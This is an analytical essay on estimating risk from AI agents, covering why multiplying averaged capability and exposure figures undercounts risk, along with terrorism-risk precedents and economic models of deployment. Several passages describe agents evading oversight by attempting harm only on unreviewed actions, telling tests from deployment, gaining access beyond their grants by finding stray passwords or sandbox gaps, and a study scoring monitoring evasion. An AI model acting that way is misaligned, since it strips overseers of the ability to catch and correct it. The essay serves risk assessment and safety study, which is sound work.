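# AI capability, the autonomy deployers grant, and what the link between them does to risk estimates

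## What capability, autonomy, permissions and exposure mean in a risk estimate

An AI agent is a software system in which one or more AI models, usually large language models, produce text and also take actions such as editing files, running code, querying databases and sending messages. How much harm an agent might do depends partly on the agent and partly on the setting chosen by its deployer, the company or person who puts it to work. Risk estimates try to combine these two factors. The factors are often linked, because people tend to give bigger jobs to more capable agents, though they sometimes tightly restrict the most capable ones.

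A software company might use the same coding agent, running on the same model, in two teams. In the payments team, the agent proposes edits to the code, and an engineer reads each edit before merging it. In the infrastructure team, the agent runs overnight with credentials for the production systems, the live servers and databases that customers depend on, and nobody checks its work until morning. The engineer in the payments team could catch a destructive command before it runs, but in the infrastructure team the same command would take effect immediately.

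### The terms and the product

Capability is what a system can do when it tries and has the tools it needs. Propensity is how likely the system is to attempt a harmful action when it has the chance. An analyst would normally treat both as properties of the agent, and so as equal in the two teams. (Even this is a simplification. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe models that can distinguish a test from real deployment, so a propensity measured in one setting may not hold in another.)

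The deployer controls most of the other factors. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Permissions are the actions the deployer allows the system to take and the data it allows the system to use. Human review is a person checking the system's actions, before or after they take effect. Together these determine the system's exposure, which is the number and importance of its opportunities to cause harm.

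Autonomy and permissions are separate properties of an agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy but hardly any power to affect the world. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback is the reverse case. Risk also depends on the importance of the systems an agent can affect. Bengio and colleagues call this criticality, and it is higher for an energy grid or a cloud platform than for a customer-service chat window.

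Exposure can also grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent with access to cloud infrastructure might create new computing resources or copy out model weights, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. Granted exposure is what the deployer meant to give, and acquired exposure is whatever the agent gains beyond that.

The simplest way to turn these terms into an estimate is to multiply them. In words, risk equals propensity times capability times exposure; in symbols,

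R = p × c × E

Here R is the expected harm over some period, p is the probability that the agent attempts something harmful at a given opportunity, and c is the probability that the attempt succeeds if nobody stops it. E is the sum of the opportunities in that period, each weighted by the harm at stake and by the chance that a harmful action gets past review. We call estimates of this form risk products.

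In this example with invented numbers, the coding agent takes 2,000 actions a month in each team, attempts something destructive once in 100,000 actions (p), and has the skill to succeed in one attempt in five (c). The payments engineers miss one bad edit in twenty, and each one they miss costs $10,000 to repair. In the infrastructure team, nobody reviews the agent's actions overnight, and the damage to live data costs $100,000. Exposure is therefore 2,000 × 1/20 × $10,000, or $1 million a month, in the payments team and 2,000 × $100,000, or $200 million a month, in the infrastructure team. Multiplying each by p × c, which is 0.000002, gives expected monthly losses of $2 and $400. Since p and c are the same in both teams, the two-hundredfold difference comes entirely from exposure.

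The example works because it fixes every factor for a known deployment. A more capable model raises c, but it may change other factors too. Its bad edits might be harder to spot, so engineers would miss more than one in twenty. The company might also stop requiring the payments team to read every edit. Multiplying separate averages for c and E gives a wrong estimate when the two vary together.

### Time horizon as the measure of capability

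Capability needs a number before anyone can put it in a product. For agents the usual one is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The agent then makes six separate runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. On a logarithmic scale of time the curve has the form

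P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task for a human and β sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The average conceals a good deal of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the remainder.

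METR states that time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Time horizon therefore belongs in c. An analyst who also enters it under E, as hours of unsupervised running, counts the same measurement twice.

The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit.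 In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

In November, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of the chart. The working-week figure is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval, so the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 remains safer to use in calculations, though its interval is wide and newer models have passed it.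 Over a year, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, while a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is also somewhat unclear what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes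 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Any estimate of how much exposure rises with each doubling of the horizon has to account for these unequal doublings.

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that in October agents inside the company completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Those rates suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far short of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that the charts badly mislead, which seems too strong because METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and have success criteria that a computer can check. The right figure for a risk estimate depends on the harm. Breaking into a server is rather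 like a METR task because its outcome can be checked. A test-suite horizon probably overstates c for harms without such a check, such as steering a company's decisions unnoticed for months.

### Design decision or upward pull

Feng and colleagues argue that a rise in c need not raise E. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and executes. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step. An observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. To show that the level is a choice, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), would run at each of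 the five levels.

This is a convincing argument about what developers can do, and the two coding teams are an example of it, but it doesn't establish what developers will do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability can influence autonomy, and one of their own examples supports this. Users who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone, which is a reason to take them out of the process.

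Their proposal for measuring autonomy ties it even more closely to capability. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a chosen success threshold. The least involvement needed would determine the agent's autonomy level. A more capable agent needs less help, so it scores as more autonomous even if its developer designed it to ask permission at every turn. A risk estimate that multiplied capability by this score, as a stand-in for exposure, would count capability twice.

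The opposing view is that deployers have reasons to loosen restrictions as models improve. Bengio and colleagues describe economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption, and warn that deployers may cut back on safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, where these are costly or slow to build. Their argument concerns competition more than capability, but it can be extended to capability. The more useful work an agent could do with a permission, the more the deployer loses by withholding it, so some deployers will probably lift restrictions over time as models improve. However, a more capable agent can also do more damage with the same permission, which is a reason to keep the restriction, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

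Some organisations assess a system's capability and its permissions separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from ExxonMobil, give every system one rating for what it can do and another for what it is allowed to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | Runs a single task on request | Carries out the work, calling the agent |
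| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, while people take every action | Gives instructions and decides |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Acts within a workflow, subject to approval, reversal or other mitigation | Supervises |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval of each step | Sets goals and constraints |
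| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Makes decisions within policies that people authorise beforehand | Sets policies |

Reviewers assess capability first, and the result caps the autonomy level, so a C3 system may run at A3 or below. They then choose a level within the cap by asking how much harm a failure could do, whether people could reverse it and who would answer for it. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, they send the system back for redesign.

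Zheng and colleagues apply the scheme to two working systems. An agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data has capability level C4 but runs at autonomy level A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. It is allowed to act because people can check its output against ground truth and undo its repairs. An assistant for oil-field engineers rates C3 and runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can take back wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. Both systems run one level below their caps, although the paper does not make that a rule.

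The scheme rates authorisation and capability separately, but its cap is enough to keep them correlated. If reviewers picked at random among the permitted levels, C1 systems would average A1 and C5 systems A3, so autonomy would still rise with capability across the company. In the two worked cases, the more capable system also has more freedom, though two cases from one firm are no evidence of a general pattern. The ratings cover only granted exposure. Acquired exposure also grows with capability, whatever the permitted level, because more capable systems are better at finding a stray password or a gap in a sandbox.

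### Three meanings of correlation

When people say that capability and exposure are correlated, they may have quite different comparisons in mind.

One correlation is across deployments at a single time. It is positive if, among all the agents at work today, the more capable ones tend to have wider permissions and less review. This matters to anyone adding up risk over a whole company or industry, because a positive correlation means the most capable systems are deployed where they can do the most harm. The correlation could also be negative, if deployers restrict their most capable models and give weaker ones more freedom on routine jobs. Comparing many deployments of one model, like the two coding teams, can't show which is true, because capability hardly varies among them.

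Another comparison follows the same deployers over time and asks whether exposure grows as models improve, but other things change over that time too. Zheng and colleagues expect that parts of the oil-field assistant's work may move from A2 to A3 as their verification tools mature, with the capability rating still at C3. Exposure would then rise for reasons unrelated to the model. When the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, almost anything else that grew that year will also appear to track it. A jump in permissions soon after a new model arrives, or a long period in which neither the model nor the permissions changed, would be better evidence of a link than two rising trends.

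The last sense of "correlation" concerns an analyst's uncertainty about the future. Someone estimating risk for 2028 doesn't know how capable agents will be by then or how much exposure deployers will have given them. If she learned that capability had turned out higher than she expected, she might raise her estimate of exposure too, because heavy investment could pay for both better models and wider use of them. Or she might lower it, if she thought alarming test results would lead companies or governments to restrict use. This correlation vanishes for a deployment where she has already measured both quantities, however closely the two have moved together in the past, and she can multiply them directly.

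Data on one of these correlations are not enough to establish the others. For example, a company may give its best model the widest permissions this year but withhold next year's model from customers. A survey of today's deployments would then show a strong positive correlation just as the correlation relevant to a forecast was turning negative.

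## What goes wrong when linked factors are multiplied

If the more capable agents also have wider permissions, most of the risk lies in a small group of deployments, and averages over all deployments describe that group poorly.

### Averages across deployments

Imagine picking one deployment at random from all those now running. Let C be the probability that a harmful attempt there succeeds, let X be the deployment's exposure, and let E[ ] stand for an average over all deployments. (The risk product R = p × c × E used E for exposure. X replaces it here because E[ ] is the usual sign for an average.) The covariance of C and X measures how far the two rise and fall together:

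Cov(C, X) = E[(C − E[C]) × (X − E[X])]

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives E[CX] − E[C]E[X] − E[C]E[X] + E[C]E[X]. Two of these terms cancel, and the rest rearranges to

E[CX] = E[C]E[X] + Cov(C, X)

A risk estimate needs E[CX], the average of the products. The product of the averages, E[C]E[X], equals it only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of deployments run a weak agent, which succeeds in 1 per cent of harmful attempts and takes 10 unreviewed actions a day. The other 10 per cent run a strong agent, which succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts and takes 200 unreviewed actions a day. The harm at stake in each action is the same in every deployment, so the number of unreviewed actions can serve as the exposure. The average success rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, and the average exposure is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29. Multiplying these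 averages gives 0.84. The true average, found by multiplying the two factors within each group first, is 0.9 × (0.01 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.20 × 200) = 4.09, almost five times as much. The difference of 3.25 is the covariance between success rate and exposure.

These figures count successes per deployment per day as if every action were a harmful attempt, so they still need to be multiplied by propensity, the share of actions that are harmful attempts. If that share is one in 100,000 and there are 1,000 deployments, multiplying the averages gives about 3 successful harmful actions a year, but the true expected number is about 15. The 100 strong deployments account for 98 per cent of those 15.

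When the link is negative, multiplying the averages overstates the risk instead. If the company cautiously gave its strong agents 10 unreviewed actions a day and its weak ones 200, the product of averages would be 5.25 and the true average 2.0, an overstatement by a factor of 2.6.

How big the error gets depends on the spread of both quantities as well as on their correlation. Dividing the covariance formula by E[C]E[X] gives

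E[CX] / (E[C]E[X]) = 1 + ρ × v₁ × v₂

where ρ is the correlation coefficient and v₁ and v₂ are the standard deviations of C and X, each divided by its mean. In the example ρ is 1 and both spreads are about 1.97, which gives 4.9. If each standard deviation were only a fifth of its mean, a perfect correlation would add just 4 per cent. A survey that found a strong correlation between capability and permissions would therefore not be enough to correct a risk estimate, unless it also reported how widely each of them varied.

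Real deployments probably differ by multiples, with some agents taking ten or a hundred times as many actions as others. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is a common model for such data. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the natural logarithms of C and X, and ρ the correlation between those logarithms. The logarithm of CX is then also normal, with variance σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. The mean of a lognormal quantity is exp(μ + half the variance), where μ is the mean of its logarithm, so the last term of the variance contributes exp(ρσ₁σ₂) to the mean of CX. The separate means of C and X already contain everything else, which leaves

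E[CX] / (E[C]E[X]) = exp(ρσ₁σ₂)

With ρ = 0.7 and both σs equal to 1, the correction is exp(0.7), or about 2. A σ of 1 means that roughly two-thirds of deployments lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If both σs were 2, which widens that range to a factor of about 7.4, the correction would be about 16. The formula is unreliable when many success rates are close to 1, because a lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which a probability can't take. Analysts who multiply medians, the values for a "typical" deployment, undercount by more than those who multiply means. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.7, they undercount by a factor of exp(1.7), or about 5.5.

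Propensity may also be correlated with the other factors. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score AI models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiply the three scores into one. They compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning raised both capability and misaligned motive. If the factors are lognormal, each correlated pair adds its own ρσσ to the exponent of the correction. Three factors with σ = 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.7 therefore need a correction of exp(2.1), or about 8.

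Because Huang and colleagues multiply each model's own scores, a link between motive and capability across models does not distort their comparison. The link would distort the result if they instead multiplied the average motive score of all 13 models by their average capability score. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' failure rates in 400 simulated cases, where a failure meant completing a harmful objective without a monitor detecting it. This is good evidence for the ranking of the models but not for the level of risk, since a score five times too low for every model would have the same correlation.

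### The dispute over threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk analysts argued about multiplied factors long before AI agents existed. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each row of a table describes one scenario and gives its probability and a measure of its damage, and the whole table is the risk. They reject "probability times consequence" in favour of "probability and consequence", because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent minor loss.

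The table also prevents the covariance error, although Kaplan and Garrick do not present it for that purpose. Each row keeps a scenario's probability next to its damage. Multiplying within each row and then adding the results gives the correct expected loss, whereas averaging each column before multiplying loses track of which probability belonged to which damage. The rows must be mutually exclusive, as the paper notes, or the same event will be counted more than once.

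In the 2000s several American methods for deciding which infrastructure to protect from terrorists used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. The research institute RAND, in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), gave it a form in which the multiplication is exact:

Threat = P(attack occurs)

Vulnerability = P(damage | attack occurs)

Consequence = E[damage | attack occurs and does damage]

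The vertical bar means "given that", and all three terms refer to the same target, type of attack and period. By the ordinary rules of probability, their product is the expected damage. The terms don't need to be independent, because each one takes the previous ones into account.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula for, among other faults, failing to adjust for correlations among its components. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) stresses that the missing correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. To see how this could happen in the coding example, suppose a second company's deployments all have a success rate of 5 per cent and 40 unreviewed actions a day. Its risk is 2.0 on either calculation. The product of averages gives the mixed company a risk of only 0.84, so a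 safety budget based on that ranking would go to the second company first, even though the mixed company's true risk is 4.09.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". In a later letter, Ezell complained that his critics' toy examples did not show that their own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample can't show how often rankings reverse in practice, which depends on the correlations and spreads in real data.

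The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted "Risk = f(T, V, C)", in which risk is some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, as a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into parts. Citing Cox, it also warned that the pitfalls of risk tools are sometimes minor and sometimes invalidate the results. This middle position seems the fairest, since the objection about correlations applies only to multiplying the components and doesn't rule out using them to break down risk.

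RAND's conditional form survives that objection, but Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that "given that it occurs" hides the attacker's reasons for attacking. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when that chance reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets a higher threshold than an impatient one, so its attacks succeed more often against the same target with the same defences. An engineer who studied only the target could not work out the probability of success given an attack.

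An AI agent that could tell when a person would check its work would create the same problem. Suppose 5 per cent of its actions escape review, and it attempts harm only on those. An analyst who multiplies the probability of an attempt by 0.05 would underestimate the risk twentyfold, because every attempt escapes review. Some models can distinguish a test from real deployment, which is a related skill, but doing so is not the same as knowing whether a reviewer will look at a particular action.

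### Exposure that grows with capability

The covariance formula applies to deployments at one time. Over several years the agents improve, and the simplest way to describe how exposure responds is a power law:

X = k × C^γ

Here k is a constant and γ is the exposure elasticity, the percentage change in exposure that goes with a 1 per cent change in capability. Putting this into the risk product gives

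R = p × C × k × C^γ = p × k × C^(1+γ)

When capability doubles, risk rises by a factor of 2^(1+γ). An analyst who updates the capability figure but leaves permissions at today's level gets a factor of 2, and so underestimates the risk by a factor of 2^γ, an error that compounds with each further doubling.

| Exposure elasticity γ | Exposure when capability doubles | True risk ÷ frozen-permissions estimate, one doubling | The same after three doublings |
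|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Falls by 29% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0 | Stays the same | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | Doubles | 2 | 8 |

A negative elasticity means that deployers restrict agents as they become more capable, so frozen permissions overstate the risk.

Before using an elasticity, an analyst has to check which measure of capability it refers to. In the risk product, capability is a probability of success, while most published trends use METR's time horizon, h. On METR's logistic curve, a 1 per cent rise in h raises the success probability P by about β × (1 − P) per cent. The percentage gain is therefore largest on tasks far beyond the agent's reach and close to zero on tasks it has nearly mastered.

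If β is set to 1 for simplicity, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds 20 per cent of the time at a harmful task that would take a skilled person eight hours. After three doublings, its horizon is 16 hours and its success rate is 67 per cent, 3.3 times as high. If exposure grows with the square root of the horizon, it grows by a factor of 2.8 over the same period, and risk grows by a factor of 9.4. Another three doublings raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.4, to 94 per cent, while exposure again grows by a factor of 2.8. Once an agent can do a harmful task fairly reliably, nearly all further growth in the risk from that task comes from exposure. At published doubling-time estimates of seven and 3.6 months, three doublings take 21 and about 11 months respectively.

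### Counting the same influence twice

Greater capability can raise risk both because harmful attempts succeed more often and because deployers give the agent more to do. It is correct to include capability once for each effect when multiplying factors to estimate risk. Double counting occurs when the same effect is included in two factors, and it may make the estimate too low or too high.

Suppose an expert puts an agent's chance of completing a data theft at 20 per cent across all deployments. Her figure already reflects that only 40 per cent of deployments give the agent the database permission it needs, and that it succeeds half the time when it has that permission. A second analyst, working on exposure, learns about the 40 per cent and multiplies her figure by it again. He gets 8 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 2.5. He could correctly use her 20 per cent unchanged, or multiply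 the 40 per cent by the 50 per cent success rate among deployments with the permission, which also gives 20 per cent.

Counting a factor twice makes a risk estimate too high if the factor is above one and too low if it is below one. Suppose a company expects each agent to do three times as much unreviewed work next year, so its analyst triples exposure. For the capability factor, he uses a forecast of harmful incidents per agent, which has also tripled because agents that do more work have more incidents. His estimate rises ninefold when it should rise threefold.

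In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a SaferAI paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a rule to avoid counting one obstacle twice. They break an attack into steps and estimate a probability for each, leaving out any step that would fail for the same reasons as an earlier one. Including both steps would make the attack look less likely than it is. Another check is to imagine the same agent without a permission its deployer granted. If the estimate of its capability would fall, that estimate already includes the effect of the permission.

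Entering the time horizon under both capability and exposure is a mistake because it hides an assumption about the elasticity. If success is roughly proportional to the horizon, as it can be on tasks that are still very hard for the agent, the estimate quadruples with every doubling of the horizon, just as it would with an elasticity of 1. If the true elasticity is 0.5, risk should rise 2.8 times per doubling, so the estimate is too high. If it is 1.5, risk should rise 5.7 times, so the estimate is too low. An analyst who believes the elasticity is 1 should say so and defend it, so that readers can check the assumption.

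### The largest possible undercount

Some of these errors have a ceiling. Let P be a probability that varies between deployments and has an average of p, and let Y be everything else in the risk product. P is never more than 1, so PY is never more than Y, and the true average E[PY] is at most E[Y]. The product of averages is p × E[Y]. Ignoring the link between P and Y can therefore make the estimate too low by a factor of at most

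E[Y] / (p × E[Y]) = 1/p

In the fleet of weak and strong agents, the average success rate was 0.029, so the undercount could have been as much as 34-fold (1/0.029), but it was 4.9-fold. For the agent that attempted harm only on unreviewed actions, the analyst had multiplied by 0.05, and the undercount was the largest possible, 20-fold (1/0.05).

The limit helps analysts decide which estimates deserve the most work. Murray and colleagues do not ask experts how AI changes any step of a cyberattack that already has a probability above 85 per cent, reasoning that a very high baseline leaves little to learn. Because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, such a step can become at most 18 per cent more likely.

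Rates have no upper limit, so an error in estimating one can be arbitrarily large. An analyst who enters 10 unreviewed actions a day when the relevant agents take 10,000 is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ignoring a link between two rates can also produce an arbitrarily large error. Suppose one company in a thousand runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each taking 1,000 actions a day, and the other companies run none. The average number of copies per company is one. The average number of daily actions per copy is also one if each company without an agent is counted as zero. Multiplying these averages gives one action a day per company, but the true average is 1,000.

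Murray and colleagues expect that improving estimates of quantities, which are unbounded, may at first help more than improving estimates of probabilities. This is good advice for agents too, because an agent's success rate and its chance of escaping review cannot exceed 1, while the number of actions it takes and the value of the systems it can reach may keep growing. Multiplying averages can still overstate the risk by any ratio, even when all the factors are probabilities. If a company gave a dangerous permission only to agents that lacked the skill to misuse it, the true risk would be zero, but the product of the averages would be positive.

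### Forecasting risk and judging a rule

A forecast and a judgement about a rule need different exposure figures. Someone forecasting the risk from a future agent has to ask what exposure deployers would give an agent that capable:

R = p × C × E[X | C]

Estimating risk is simpler for a regulator or safety team considering a rule that fixes permissions. The rule sets exposure at the same level x₀ for every agent, whatever its capability. This removes the link between capability and exposure, so the risk under the rule is p × C × x₀. If the rule gave every deployment in the earlier example 29 unreviewed actions a day, the average would be 0.029 × 29, or 0.84. This product of averages is correct when all deployments have equal permissions, although it is wrong for the deployments as they are.

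To estimate the benefit of a rule that caps permissions, an analyst has to compare risk under the rule with risk without it. Suppose permissions would otherwise grow in proportion to capability (an elasticity of 1). Three doublings of capability then raise risk 64-fold without the rule and eightfold if the rule holds permissions at today's level, so the rule prevents seven-eighths of the future risk. An analyst who held permissions fixed in both cases would get eightfold each time and wrongly conclude that the rule had no benefit.

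A permission rule also sets only the exposure that deployers grant, so the estimate needs a separate term for any exposure the AI acquires beyond that. Deployers may adapt to the rule too. For example, a company limited to 20 unreviewed actions per agent per day can run ten times as many agents.

Brown and Cox give an example of how adaptation can change the best defence. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Without any protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on B, which saves 900,000 lives if a successful attack uses B, or defend against both more lightly, which saves 800,000 whichever plan is used. An attacker who knows only these odds would choose B, which makes concentrating on B the better defence. If he can find out beforehand whether B will work, he attacks with B 60 per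 cent of the time and switches to A otherwise. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while the split defence saves 576,000.

Cox recommends a two-level model for situations in which an attacker responds to a defender's choices. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those predictions to choose a defence. The same method would suit permission rules, where deployers, and perhaps the agents themselves, respond to the rules.

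Forecasters' own uncertainty is another source of covariance. Suppose an analyst thinks that future capability is equally likely to be 1 or 4 on some scale, and that exposure will equal capability. Both averages are 2.5, so multiplying them gives 6.25, but the expected value of the product is (1 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 2 = 8.5. Kaplan and Garrick make the more general point that risk is relative to the observer. For example, reaching into a mailbox seems safe to a man who doesn't know there is a rattlesnake inside.

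It is uncertain how useful forecasts will be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that it will be hard to forecast the level at which each capability becomes critical for loss of control, and notes that thresholds for individual capabilities usually don't account for capabilities that compound one another. This is a reason to set fixed permissions where possible. If a rule fixing them works, the risk still depends on the agent's capability, but analysts no longer have to predict how deployers would have responded to that capability.

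### Four repairs

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical sectors. Analysts have no standard way to treat linked factors, but they have four main options, which suit different data and questions.

One way to account for the links between factors is to write the estimate as a chain of conditional probabilities, as RAND did. Murray and colleagues quote an AI version by Wisakanto and others, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse. A chain like this is always arithmetically correct, but it is hard to fill in. Experts may supply an overall probability when the formula needs a conditional one. The number of conditions also grows quickly, and the last of ten yes-or-no steps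 could depend on 512 combinations of outcomes from the previous nine.

Murray and colleagues condition each step on the success of the steps before it but, for computational reasons, do not condition every factor on all the others. They acknowledge omitting the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, even though more people might attack if success were more likely. They mention two shortcuts. One is to add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that influences several steps. The other, for when the cause is unknown, is to impose a correlation with a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions without changing any of them. The shared cause is usually the better choice for agents because capability is an obvious candidate and evaluators can measure it.

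An explicit elasticity needs only one extra number, which makes it convenient for industry-wide forecasts. It also makes the assumption visible, so a reader who thinks γ is 0.2 instead of 0.5 can redo the calculation. But a constant γ implies a smooth curve, so it cannot describe deployers who leave permissions unchanged for months and then widen them all at once, or who withhold one particular model. Asking experts to estimate each factor at several capability levels avoids the power law. Murray and colleagues do this with about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Because they also ask about the number of attackers at each level, their method captures much of the link between capability and attempts, leaving out the covariance that remains at a given level. An elasticity for trends also does not account for differences between deployments at one date, so some estimates need both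 corrections.

Analysts can account for those differences directly by estimating risk separately for each type of deployment. They treat weak and strong agents, or supervised and unsupervised ones, as separate rows, multiply the factors within each row, and add the results, weighted by each type's share of deployments. In the earlier example, this gives exactly 4.09 if the two types are internally uniform. In practice, some covariance will remain within each type, but it shrinks as the deployments within a type become more alike.

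The main danger of this method is missing a rare type of deployment that carries most of the risk. A random sample of 20 deployments has a 12 per cent chance of including none of the strong agents that make up a tenth of the total. An analyst with such a sample would estimate 0.1 and be wrong by a factor of about 40. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a row for "other" scenarios with its own probability, so that the analyst at least estimates what the sample may have missed. Finer categories also leave less data in each. When Huang and colleagues matched scores to individual scenarios, the correlation with failure rates fell from 0.84 to 0.57. They had only 20 test cases for each model and scenario, so chance alone could have moved a failure rate by ten percentage points or more.

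The remaining option is to merge the linked factors and estimate their product directly. A company with good incident records could count successful harmful actions per thousand deployments without separating capability from exposure, which avoids the error of leaving out their covariance. Murray and colleagues use similar reasoning when they leave a step undivided because data describe its outcome but not how it came about. However, there are no incidents to count for harms that have never happened, and a record from last year's agents and permissions may be a poor guide to next year's.

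A merged figure also helps little in judging a rule. A company that counted 15 incidents among its 1,000 deployments last year would know its overall risk fairly well, but not what a limit of 20 unreviewed actions per deployment per day would achieve. With separate figures for weak and strong agents, it could calculate the effect. The limit would leave the weak agents untouched and cut the strong ones from 200 actions to 20. The average would fall from 4.09 to 0.49, and expected incidents from about 15 a year to about two.

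## Economic models of how much authority a deployer gives

An exposure elasticity describes how much exposure changes with capability, but not why a deployer would respond that way. Economic models derive the response from the deployer's gains and losses. Four models published between 2020 and 2026 give different answers, and all four depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. They show what could happen and which quantities would determine it.

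### A firm that deploys less as its AI improves

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that makes two choices together: how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). The firm takes three other quantities as given. Capability, θ, is how productive each deployed unit of AI is. Readiness, μ, covers the redesigned workflows and staff learning that make AI more useful. Breach loss, λ, measures how much damage follows if an outsider breaks in through the AI, and it is lower in a firm that has walled off its databases from one another. The firm's profit is

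π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λ × α × a(θ) − d

The first term is the value of the deployed AI. The second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which grows faster the more widely the firm deploys. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, which rises with wider deployment because attackers have more ways in, and falls with security spending that closes some of them. Multiplying that probability by the damage, λ × α × a(θ), gives the expected breach loss. The last term is security spending.

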